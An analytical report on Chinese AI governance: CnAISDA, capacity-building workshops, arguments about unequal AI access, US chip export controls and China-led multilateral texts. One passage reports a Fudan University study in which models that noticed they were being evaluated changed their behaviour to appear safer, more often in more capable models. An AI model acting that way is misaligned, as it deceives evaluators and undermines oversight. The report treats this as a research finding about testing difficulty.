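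The same worry applies when China is the supplier. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the opening of the World AI Conference in July 2026 that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. A year earlier, at a workshop for foreign officials, China's Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had presented DeepSeek's model as a low-cost, open alternative that set "a new paradigm for global AI development" (*Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu*, 2025). A government that builds its services on Chinese models is still a consumer, though an open model gives it more control than a closed one. If Beijing restricts foreign access to China's open-source models, as the press reported it might, that government could lose future versions and updates.

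If dependence on foreign suppliers made safety impossible, almost no country could be safe, even with training programmes, because very few could ever build frontier AI. It is more sensible to claim that a country is safer with some expertise of its own and more than one supplier. That supports spreading contracts across suppliers, keeping copies of open models and training local testers, none of which requires a domestic frontier developer.

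### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China has a great deal of AI capability, so its own institutions are a test of whether safety capacity follows. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Eight institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. The government did not have to choose between rival bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing for the role.

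Singer and colleagues studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that it mainly represents China abroad. It did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test frontier models itself. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little connection with AI, and they suggested that it might be there to speak for industry. They judged that the government supported the association mostly in order to take part in international discussions.

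The article in AI Frontiers repeated the points about staff and budget after the Shanghai conference of July 2025. It comes from the same researchers and draws largely on the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing.

CnAISDA's members have more capacity than the association itself. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research academy, all test models. Some tests cover outputs that harm China's national image, and others cover help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the testing hard to judge. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had done little on risks such as strategic deception by AI systems before the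 Shanghai laboratory's 2025 assessment, and China's safety work remained far less mature than US work.

China's national standards had a similar gap. In April 2025 the country's standards body issued three final standards for generative AI security. The basic one lists 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of "core socialist values". According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, a preparatory document had also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters left these out of both the draft and the final standard. By then, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete with the world's best, but this had not led the government to require tests for the gravest risks.

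China's history also suggests that people can learn about the dangers of AI before their country reaches the frontier. Some Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The idea of a national AI safety institute came from abroad, after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Chinese experts learned much of this at conferences and in joint work with foreign colleagues. Building models may have helped with practical testing, since some of the best Chinese evaluators, including the Shanghai laboratory, also develop AI.

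CnAISDA has since paid more attention to evaluation. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a meeting the association organised in Shanghai in July 2026 for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, presented his team's work on automating tests of frontier models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an AI developer's safety practices are. This was still a meeting of experts, with no announcement that the association could require a company to submit a model.

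Yao also said that countries cannot achieve AI safety in isolation, and that trust comes from open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the worry about foreign suppliers. If a Chinese or American institute declares a model from its own country safe, foreigners have little reason to believe it until their own testers can get the same result. An evaluator that relied on nobody abroad would be less useful, even to its own government.

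### Does defence need comparable tools?

The main objection to building frontier AI to keep a country safe is that it creates the hazard it is meant to counter. Singer and colleagues point out that, as Chinese models advance, poorly understood dangers could appear first in a Chinese laboratory. If that happened, the systems a country had built to protect itself would endanger both that country and everyone else.

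More developers can also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five developers and 18% for twenty. To lower the total to 5% with twenty developers, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.25% a year.

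The real figures are unknown, and the risks are not independent, because developers copy each other's methods and react to each other's releases. A new developer might reduce the total risk if it discovered better safeguards and shared them. But someone who recommends building frontier AI for safety has to claim that this benefit would outweigh the added risk, and the argument about skills and suppliers doesn't support that claim.

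The usual reply is that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Wang Ying, a cybersecurity official in the city of Xi'an, argued for "fighting AI with AI" in a March 2025 essay summarised by AI Safety in China. He wrote that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses automatically and very quickly, while defenders still have to wait for people to check each step. As an example of AI helping defenders, he cited Google's discovery in November 2024 of an old flaw in OpenSSL, software that much of the internet uses for encryption. Wang was a local official, so his essay is only weak evidence of what the central government thinks.

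His argument works well for cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. The defender needs a strong model, but its country doesn't have to build one, because the defender could buy one or download an open one. The case for building would become much stronger if the companies with the best models sold their cyber abilities only to their own governments and a few allies. Countries outside that group would then face attackers with better tools than their own, and training in how to test models would not close the gap.

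Having equally capable AI matters less against other dangers. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, disease monitoring, vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies would protect a country more than an AI model with the same skill. A second system that people cannot control is no defence against loss of control. AI can help to monitor other AI systems, but it has to be reliable, and a more powerful system is not necessarily more reliable.

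More capable models may also be harder to test. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave models tasks with open or subtle hints that an evaluation was under way, then checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. Models sometimes changed their behaviour to appear safer, and the more capable ones did so more often. Tests on older models could miss this problem, so evaluators have good reason to want access to the newest ones. But the finding also suggests that when a country builds more powerful AI, its own evaluators' work becomes harder.

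### What the workshops teach

If Chinese officials believed that poor countries need AI capability mainly to protect themselves from AI, China's training for those countries should include a good deal about safety. China provides much of this training through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it founded with Zambia at the United Nations in December 2024. In May 2026 Fu told the Group that it had held four open meetings and organised three workshops in China, bringing together nearly 200 representatives of member states. The count seems to include a workshop from September 2024, before the Group existed.

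Web searches have not found a detailed agenda for any of the three workshops. For the first, in Shanghai, Ma Zhaoxu promised lectures on AI trends, global governance and the use of AI in industry, as well as site visits and conversations with business leaders (Ma (2024), in *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*).

The second workshop brought 37 people from 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University for six days in May 2025, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). Ma asked the international community to give development and security equal emphasis, and told the guests that they would meet experts on both AI development and governance and visit companies to see how AI is used in education, travel and healthcare. Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*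 names Xue Lan as the keynote speaker. Xue advises China's State Council and has co-signed warnings about loss of control over AI, so he may well have discussed that risk, but the university gave no title for his lecture.

Sun Xiaobo opened the October workshop with an appeal for innovation, fairness and joint governance, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) reported that officials and experts from 20 countries visited robotics centres, universities and medical institutions over six days. CGTN covered a session that week on AI in healthcare, education and green development.

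The guests' remarks were mostly about growth and technology. A Kenyan official at the second workshop hoped to take home ideas to energise his country's economy. Zambia's ambassador to the UN praised Chinese help with weather warnings and farming. At the third workshop, a mathematician from Belarus was impressed that every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch. The guests were speaking to Chinese state media and city officials, so they were unlikely to complain. But China and Zambia had surveyed UN members about what they wanted from the Group, and the emphasis on applications may partly reflect what governments asked for.

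More is known about what was taught in a longer course, separate from the three workshops. China's science ministry held it in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026 for 21 people from 12 developing countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) lists the topics of 17 of the 18 lecturers. Eight spoke about applications and industry, including steel production, smartphones and using seismic waves to find minerals and fuel. Five covered economic strategy and theory, one covered technical standards, and one explained how China balances development and security.

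The organisers placed only two lectures under "AI safety and governance", one on how governments can use AI in their own work and the other on managing information. None of the 17 topics was testing models, responding to incidents or preventing loss of control. The standards lecture may have touched on testing, and lecturers can go beyond their titles. Even so, participants would have heard far more about selling phones with AI in them than about checking whether a model is dangerous, which they would need to know to set up a safety institute.

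Another Chinese programme that month gave safety a larger share. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, advertised three days of training on AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong, mainly for officials from developing countries. Early applicants came from Ethiopia, Cambodia, Iraq and elsewhere. The programme had three leading lecturers. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction, was to speak about international agreement on AI safety. A security executive was to speak about protecting AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The third lecture was on technology trends and inclusive development. Chinese organisers can evidently find safety lecturers when they want to, although three days is enough only for an introduction.

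At the end of May 2026, the Group of Friends and the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) held a workshop in Zhejiang province for officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials* describes a five-day study tour in Hangzhou for about 20 people, with sessions on national AI strategies, regulation, coordination between ministries and opportunities for small businesses. These sessions would help a government write and enforce rules, which is part of safety capacity. The published outline does not mention technical testing or emergency planning.

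Li Junhua, the Chinese diplomat who heads UN DESA, told workshop participants that AI brings complex risks needing urgent attention. But he said gaps in governance matter because they keep small firms from using AI to innovate and create jobs, and may hold back the UN's development goals (United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*). He did not mention accidents or attacks. His argument for better governance, much like Ding Xuexiang's argument for good brakes, was that it helps development.

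The 5,000 training places that Xi promised in July 2026 would come to 1,000 a year if spread evenly over five years, several times the pace of the three workshops. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), podcast notes about the conference from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the places "specialized" without naming the speciality, and web searches have found no curriculum. If one place in twenty went to someone learning to test models or handle incidents, China would train 250 such people, more than twice the full-time staff with which Britain's institute began. Xi did not say how China would divide the places. In the same speech he announced centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

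## The argument that unequal access to AI is itself a danger

A country could train excellent safety testers and still have no say over the AI systems that a few foreign companies build and its own citizens use. Chinese officials separately argue that if AI stays concentrated in a few countries and firms, other countries will fall further behind, depend on foreign suppliers and live under rules they did not help to write. This is a complaint about injustice, and it becomes an argument about security only if the imbalance also makes conflict, coercion or misuse more likely.

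### "A game of the rich"

Xi Jinping gave the argument its slogan at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024, when he said that AI should be for everyone, "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", in the English text from Beijing Municipal Government (2024). Fu Cong repeated the line at the Security Council on 19 December. The official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) gives the phrase as "a game for the rich and the powerful", perhaps only because the translator was different.

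Fu added that AI is not a cake for a small group to divide, and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs it. He opposed "small enclaves with high walls", a criticism of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. He said such barriers go against the laws of the market, disrupt supply chains and deny developing countries their right to use new technology on equal terms.

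These reasons concern economics and fairness. Fu asked for equal attention to security and development and warned against letting fear "paralyse our progress", but he did not repeat his October warning about weak links in global security. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi gave a moral reason for sharing AI, that it "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". If everyone's writing and research went into the technology, no company or country has an obvious right to keep it to itself.

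Researchers at Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, have made a similar case. In a report publicised by the World Internet Conference (2026), they warn of a new age of inequality in access to "intelligence itself", which they blame on the concentration of computing power, proprietary models and highly skilled people.

### How wide the divide is

The United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for the other 191 UN members. The figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), as reported in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 with a strictly scientific mandate.

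People's use of AI is less lopsided. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. That is still less than a proportional share, since more than four-fifths of humanity lives in those countries. Use also varies widely, from two people in three in some rich economies to close to one in twenty in many of the poorest countries.

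Investment in AI depends more on where computing power is than on where users are. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council in December 2024 that companies such as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to put about $250 billion into AI infrastructure by 2025. At the same meeting, Britain's representative said his country had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries, less than one three-thousandth of that amount.

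The UN panel counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no active part in the main talks on AI governance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

China's own place in these figures is awkward for its argument. The country has more computing power than any other except the United States, and Fu called it "a major AI Power" in his December speech. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote after Xi's Shanghai speech that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained.

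### What other governments ask for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the security argument more directly than Fu did. He told the Council in December 2024 that a world of AI haves and have-nots would be one of "perpetual instability". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who briefed the same meeting, said fair access to tools, training and infrastructure mattered for global stability as well as fairness.

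African governments were more specific. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, said the AI divide "is about sovereignty itself" and about security. He asked for training in how to assess AI security, because knowledge means survival as well as power. Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone said AI-made disinformation could break up "fragile social fabrics" in countries still building their digital infrastructure. He wanted help to include local expertise, regulators and legal institutions as well as technology transfer. Mozambique's foreign minister also called for technology transfer, but listed disinformation, cybercrime and terrorists' use of AI among the dangers.

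Guyana's ambassador supported a global AI fund because small developing states risk missing the benefits altogether. Ecuador's foreign minister said the Global South must not let "critical barriers" prevent it from adopting AI, but she also warned that access by "terrorist and criminal groups" threatens international security. It is hard to widen states' access while restricting these groups when anyone can download a model.

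So the demand for access does not depend on Chinese sources. Only China and Russia objected to technology restrictions in that debate, but others may have held back because Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, was chairing it. Algeria, Mozambique and Ecuador all asked for binding rules on military AI as well as help with development, and none of them suggested that access should come before safety.

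Guterres returned to the subject in Shanghai in July 2026, on the day of Xi's keynote. In *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that many developing countries get "just a trickle" of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment, and that AI could widen divides "in income, in opportunity, in security". He asked for affordable computing power and open models that countries can adapt. He also asked for common approaches to testing and risk assessment, arguing that systems that cross borders need shared standards across borders.

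### Whether the inequality is dangerous

Guterres did not explain how a gap in AI would produce instability, but UNDP suggests part of an answer. Countries that adopt AI slowly may gain less from it and be more exposed to lost jobs, misinformation and rising demand for energy and water. That could strain a weak government. But these are forecasts, and as with the evidence on poverty and conflict, the cause is hard to isolate because a country with little AI usually has other problems that could lead to unrest.

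Coercion is a more direct danger, because a government whose hospitals or tax offices run on a foreign AI system may have to give in when the supplier's government threatens to switch it off. Military advantage is another, since a state with far better AI-guided weapons could bully or attack a neighbour. More access to chatbots would not protect the weaker country from this, and supplying it with similar weapons could start an arms race.

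Unequal access to a dangerous technology can make the world safer. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons and the others promise not to acquire them. In return, every member is entitled to receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Most governments resent the division but prefer it to a world with many more nuclear powers. A similar bargain for AI would spread medical and farming tools while limiting who can build or hold the most dangerous systems. The comparison is imperfect, because one powerful AI model can serve both peaceful and dangerous purposes.

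Having a say in AI rules is separate from having access to the technology, although Fu put the two in one sentence. Governments could give Zambia an equal vote on the rules without sending it any chips. A country could also have plenty of cheap AI services but no influence over the companies that provide them. If the main grievance is exclusion from decisions, seats, expert staff and travel money would do more to address it than computing power.

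The gap between countries would also narrow if the leading ones slowed down. A worldwide limit on the most powerful systems would give the others time to catch up, so concern about inequality is no reason to reject it, though it is a reason to reject a limit that binds only newcomers.

### Applications, weights and chips

"Access to AI" can mean three different things, and the balance between benefit and danger is different for each.

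Access to applications means using a system that runs on a supplier's computers. It is the quickest way for a clinic or a small business to benefit. More users will mean more fraud, but the supplier can contain much of the harm by refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. This kind of access also makes users dependent on the supplier and its government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to some advanced AI models, including their use through an API, which connects a customer's software to a model over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had not treated remote use of software as an export. A foreign customer's access to an American model can now depend on a US government decision, even if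 the company is willing to sell.

Access to model weights reverses that balance. A country that has downloaded a model can adapt it to its own languages and keep using it whatever the developer's government decides. But the developer cannot take back a dangerous model or stop people from training its safeguards away. It also cannot limit a public release to poor countries, so a model published to help clinics in Lusaka is equally available to an extortion gang in London.

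Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, defended open models before the Security Council in December 2024. He argued that open software has historically been more secure than proprietary software, that predictions of a flood of AI disinformation had been overblown, and that there was no evidence of existential risk from the AI of the time. The record of open software is only partly relevant, because fixing a flaw in a shared program benefits everyone, but if a model is good at attacking computer networks, improving the next version does nothing about the copies that criminals already have.

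LeCun was also talking about weaker systems than those that worried Sun Xiaobo in August 2026. When the United Nations (2026) announced its scientific panel's report, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Kendra Schaefer wrote in the DigiChina collection that the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more capable. Wider access to weak models probably adds little danger, but widening access becomes riskier with each stronger release.

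Weights are also of little use without chips. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said its Kimi K3 model had 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). They would fill 2.8 terabytes if stored at one byte each. An H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need about 20 of them just to hold the model. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut that to 10. Many ministries and universities could not afford even 10.

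A criminal gang gains little from owning a few chips, because it could rent a server instead. The larger worry is a state or company that gathers thousands of them to train powerful systems or run military ones. Chips are physical objects, so governments can restrict them more easily than files, though smugglers still get some through. Unlike model weights, which can be copied without taking anything from anyone else, chips resemble Fu's cake because a chip in one data centre is not available to another.

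### Export controls and "overstretching"

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reports that when the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, it said it wanted to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The firm's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025) explains that a January 2025 rule had a broader aim, to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

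Dropping it left an opening. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained advanced Nvidia chips there without the necessary licences. Others rented computing power from foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against both practices. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* reports that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on.

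China responded that Washington was "overstretching" national security, the phrase Xi had used in July. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings between other countries. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in normal trade.

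The United States replies that its controls are narrower than China claims. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the Commerce Department said it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business and is restricting only uses that threaten national security. The department exempted certain systems that recommend products or posts in online shops and on social media. That exemption fits a concern with military and frontier uses better than a plan to hold back Chinese business in general.

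Other American decisions fit the Chinese account better. In January 2026 the department began to consider H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions that include independent testing and customer checks, but also proof of sufficient supply in the United States, which is as much an industrial aim as a security one. Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, argued in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that pressure from Congress and rivalry between departments had driven the November rule. Those pressures may explain the rule's timing, but they do not show that the security concern is false.

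China has avoided that concern in its statements. On 12 November a reporter asked about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long worked with China's defence industry, had bought H200 chips despite the controls. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the case and repeated China's objection to overstretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). That objection implies that some national security restrictions are legitimate, and restrictions on chips for a university with defence ties would seem to be among them. Beijing would have a stronger case if it said which controls it considers legitimate.

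China, like the United States, stretches the concept of national security to cover AI, and each government objects when the other does so. Chen Yixin included AI in his list of security struggles. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests".

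The five countries on the American list have the best claim to unfair treatment, because Washington is restricting them for what their customers might do. Their public response was mild. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told an interviewer "We will comply" and said his government was tightening its own controls. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also cited an estimate by the bank CIMB that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in the worst case, with data centres disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction postponed. Indonesia said it was studying the effects on investment and supply chains and remained committed to transparent trade under international law, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026).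 Neither government used China's language about overstretching in these remarks, though both rely on American chips and had reason to be careful.

One exemption may make their dependence worse. American companies can still receive qualifying shipments in the five countries without a licence if they report them. A Malaysian firm that wants to build its own data centre therefore faces a licensing obstacle that an American competitor in Malaysia can avoid. Amir said that the large cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and use their capacity mainly for themselves. So data centres in Malaysia do not necessarily give Malaysians much computing power of their own.

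### American or Chinese suppliers

Restrictions like these make Chinese technology more attractive. Ng and Chan report that people across the developing world find China's open models appealing and often cheaper than American models, most of which are closed. In Shanghai, Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success".

Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese tools as a rare opportunity for China to make the world dependent on "the Chinese stack", the models, software and hardware that work together. She sees WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, as one way to draw developing countries in, though China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not been very successful. If she is right, a country that uses Chinese tools to escape American control becomes dependent on China instead.

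The exchange may still be worthwhile, because a government with two possible suppliers can bargain with both. A second source of chips is harder to find. Huawei showed a large AI computing system at the Shanghai conference, but Li Qiang's remark about a chip shortage the year before suggests that China may have few to spare. A ministry could easily end up running a Chinese model on American chips, which would expose it to decisions made in both Beijing and Washington.

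Some countries are working with both the United States and China. India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in late 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, and it also belongs to BRICS, one of the groupings for which Xi promised a centre for AI applications. Most poor countries have neither India's market nor its engineers, so they will have less power to refuse when a supplier asks them to choose a side.

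Costigan thinks China's offer to protect countries from exclusion is persuasive to leaders whose countries have no frontier AI company, which means most of the world's leaders. She doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model from local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to rely less on Chinese models. The project fits Xi's principle that AI should not erode the uniqueness of cultures, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

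## How multilateral texts order development and frontier risk

Nearly every document on AI that China has drafted for other governments includes a promise of equal access to the technology. China drafted or led six main ones between October 2023 and July 2026. Other states formally agreed to two of them, a UN General Assembly resolution and the agreement founding WAICO, the new AI organisation in Shanghai. The other four are Chinese proposals and plans, which do not bind other governments.

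Drafters of a multilateral text have to put either development or safety first, decide who must act, and include funding or leave it out, whereas a speaker can praise both goals without ranking them. If Chinese officials put development first, that priority should be visible in these drafting choices, especially in how the texts treat frontier-risk limits, which are rules that restrict building or releasing the most capable AI systems because of possible severe harm. One such limit is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a developer has to stop or add safeguards.

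### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 plan

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 has a preamble that gives development and security equal weight, followed by eleven proposals. The first is that AI should serve people, on the condition that it protects society's security and respects people's rights. The fourth affirms every country's equal right to develop and use AI and opposes blocking other countries' progress. In the fifth, China proposed grading and testing AI systems by risk, and asked developers to make them easier to explain and keep them always under human control. The last covers help for developing countries, alongside support for discussing an international AI governance body under the UN.

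Most of the text's demands on governments are phrased as things they "should" do, such as exchanging information, working together to prevent risks and, for large countries in particular, being cautious about military AI. Developers have the duty to keep AI under human control, but no agency is assigned to check that they do. The text provides no money and sets no deadlines. China has nonetheless kept using it, submitting it that November as its contribution to a UN commission's work on science and technology in the age of AI (China, 2025).

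The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024, so no government, including the American one, objected strongly enough to force a vote. The resolution is a recommendation, which no court can enforce. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) quotes a summary by China's UN mission. The summary lists general principles, such as putting people first, followed by practical help for developing countries, more influence for them in AI governance, and an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The item on the business environment fits China's complaints about American export controls. The summary contains nothing on testing, thresholds or loss of control.

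Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the UN's Summit of the Future that September. According to AI Safety in China, China offered developing countries cooperation on research and applications, exchange programmes, help with AI literacy and work on data. It also backed "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" that take account of developing countries' interests, and proposed assessing risks jointly, which would give poorer countries some part in judging the technology's dangers as well as in using it.

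Earlier the same month, a Chinese standards committee had published a domestic AI safety framework that covered much graver dangers, including help with biological weapons and AI that people can no longer control. The committee offered few technical measures against them, but Chinese officials could already describe frontier risks when they wrote a plan about training and data for the Global South.

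The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The first of its thirteen points is about seizing the opportunities of AI, and the next ones cover innovation, industrial uses and infrastructure. Safety is tenth and capacity-building twelfth. Nearly all the instructions begin with "we need to" or "we call for", and none specifies a sum of money or a date. Only the eleventh point is backed by institutions. It supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which were already UN projects. The preamble mentions "unprecedented risks" and the aim of keeping AI controllable, but the plan omits the 2023 demand for permanent human control.

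### The texts of July 2026

A year later, the same conference produced several documents. On 16 July, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement. The next day, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments released a plan with eight initiatives. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists them in order: data, computing power, open source, applications, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good.

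Only Chinese departments issued the plan, so these commitments are China's. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) notes, for instance, that China will deepen cooperation on applying AI across industries. The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". This is a consultancy's inference, but a reasonable one given the plan's timing and its overlap with WAICO's functions.

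The conference also issued a chair's statement, whose wording other delegations did not have to accept. The fifteen items in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) begin with innovation, and the first six are mostly about development. Items seven to ten cover dangers and go further on frontier risk than any of the six main texts. Under these items, AI must always remain under human control. The newest systems could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so the world's leading AI companies should "advance R&D with prudence" and give their models guardrails. AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and their behaviour must be traceable. The tenth item adds emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" but does not name anyone to run them.

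The table sets out the six main texts and the chair's statement.

| Text | What comes first | Who should do what | Money, body or deadline | Severe risk, testing and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI that serves people, with society's security as a premise | States "should" cooperate; developers keep AI under human control | Support for discussing a UN body | Tests by level of risk; permanent human control; no threshold |
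| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | General principles, then help for developing countries | Encourages states to cooperate | None in the Chinese mission's summary | None in the mission's summary |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Cooperation on research and applications | China offers exchanges, training and data work | Exchange programmes; no sum in AI Safety in China's summary | Joint risk assessments; shared frameworks |
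| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Seizing opportunities | "We need to" act; leading AI countries "encouraged" to help others | Support for two UN bodies | Risk assessment and a testing system; no threshold, nothing on loss of control |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Human-centred AI available to all | Members pay contributions; a Council takes decisions | Council, Secretariat and budget; starts after three ratifications | Tackling risks is the last of four purposes; no testing function |
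| AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, July 2026 | Supply of data | China "will" deepen cooperation | Backing of the planning agency; no sum in published summaries | Safety governance is seventh of eight initiatives |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Innovation | Leading companies "should" be prudent | Global emergency mechanisms, with no body named | Human control, guardrails and limits on agents; no threshold |

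None of the texts in the table that these sources give in full contains a capability threshold, and the summaries of the others don't mention one. The chair's statement covers frontier risk at the greatest length, but it has the least formal backing of the July 2026 documents.

### A capacity clause beside a risk clause

The 2025 plan has a clause on capacity-building and a clause on safety of roughly the same length, which makes them easy to compare.

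Point 12, on capacity-building, places international cooperation on it "high on the agenda of global AI governance", while point 10, on safety, contains no similar ranking. In point 12, China encourages "leading countries in AI" to support developing countries through measures such as infrastructure, joint laboratories, platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments, training programmes, events that match AI suppliers with customers, and shared datasets. Some of these, such as the laboratories and training courses, could be counted a year later.

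Point 10 has more verbs, and individually they are stronger. "We need to" assess risks in good time, explore different rules for different levels of risk, build a testing system, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses, spend more on research and make AI easier to interpret. A safety institute could use most of this list as a work programme. But "we" might mean governments, companies or everyone at the conference, and the text doesn't specify which models need a test, who would run it, or what result would keep a model off the market. The harms it lists are risks and threats in general, weak data protection, and misuse.

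A company could therefore comply fully with point 10, test its new model, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. Point 10 would be as detailed as point 12 if it encouraged leading AI countries to have independent testers examine their most capable models, publish the results and hold back any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Even with the weak verb "encourage", that would be a limit on frontier risk.

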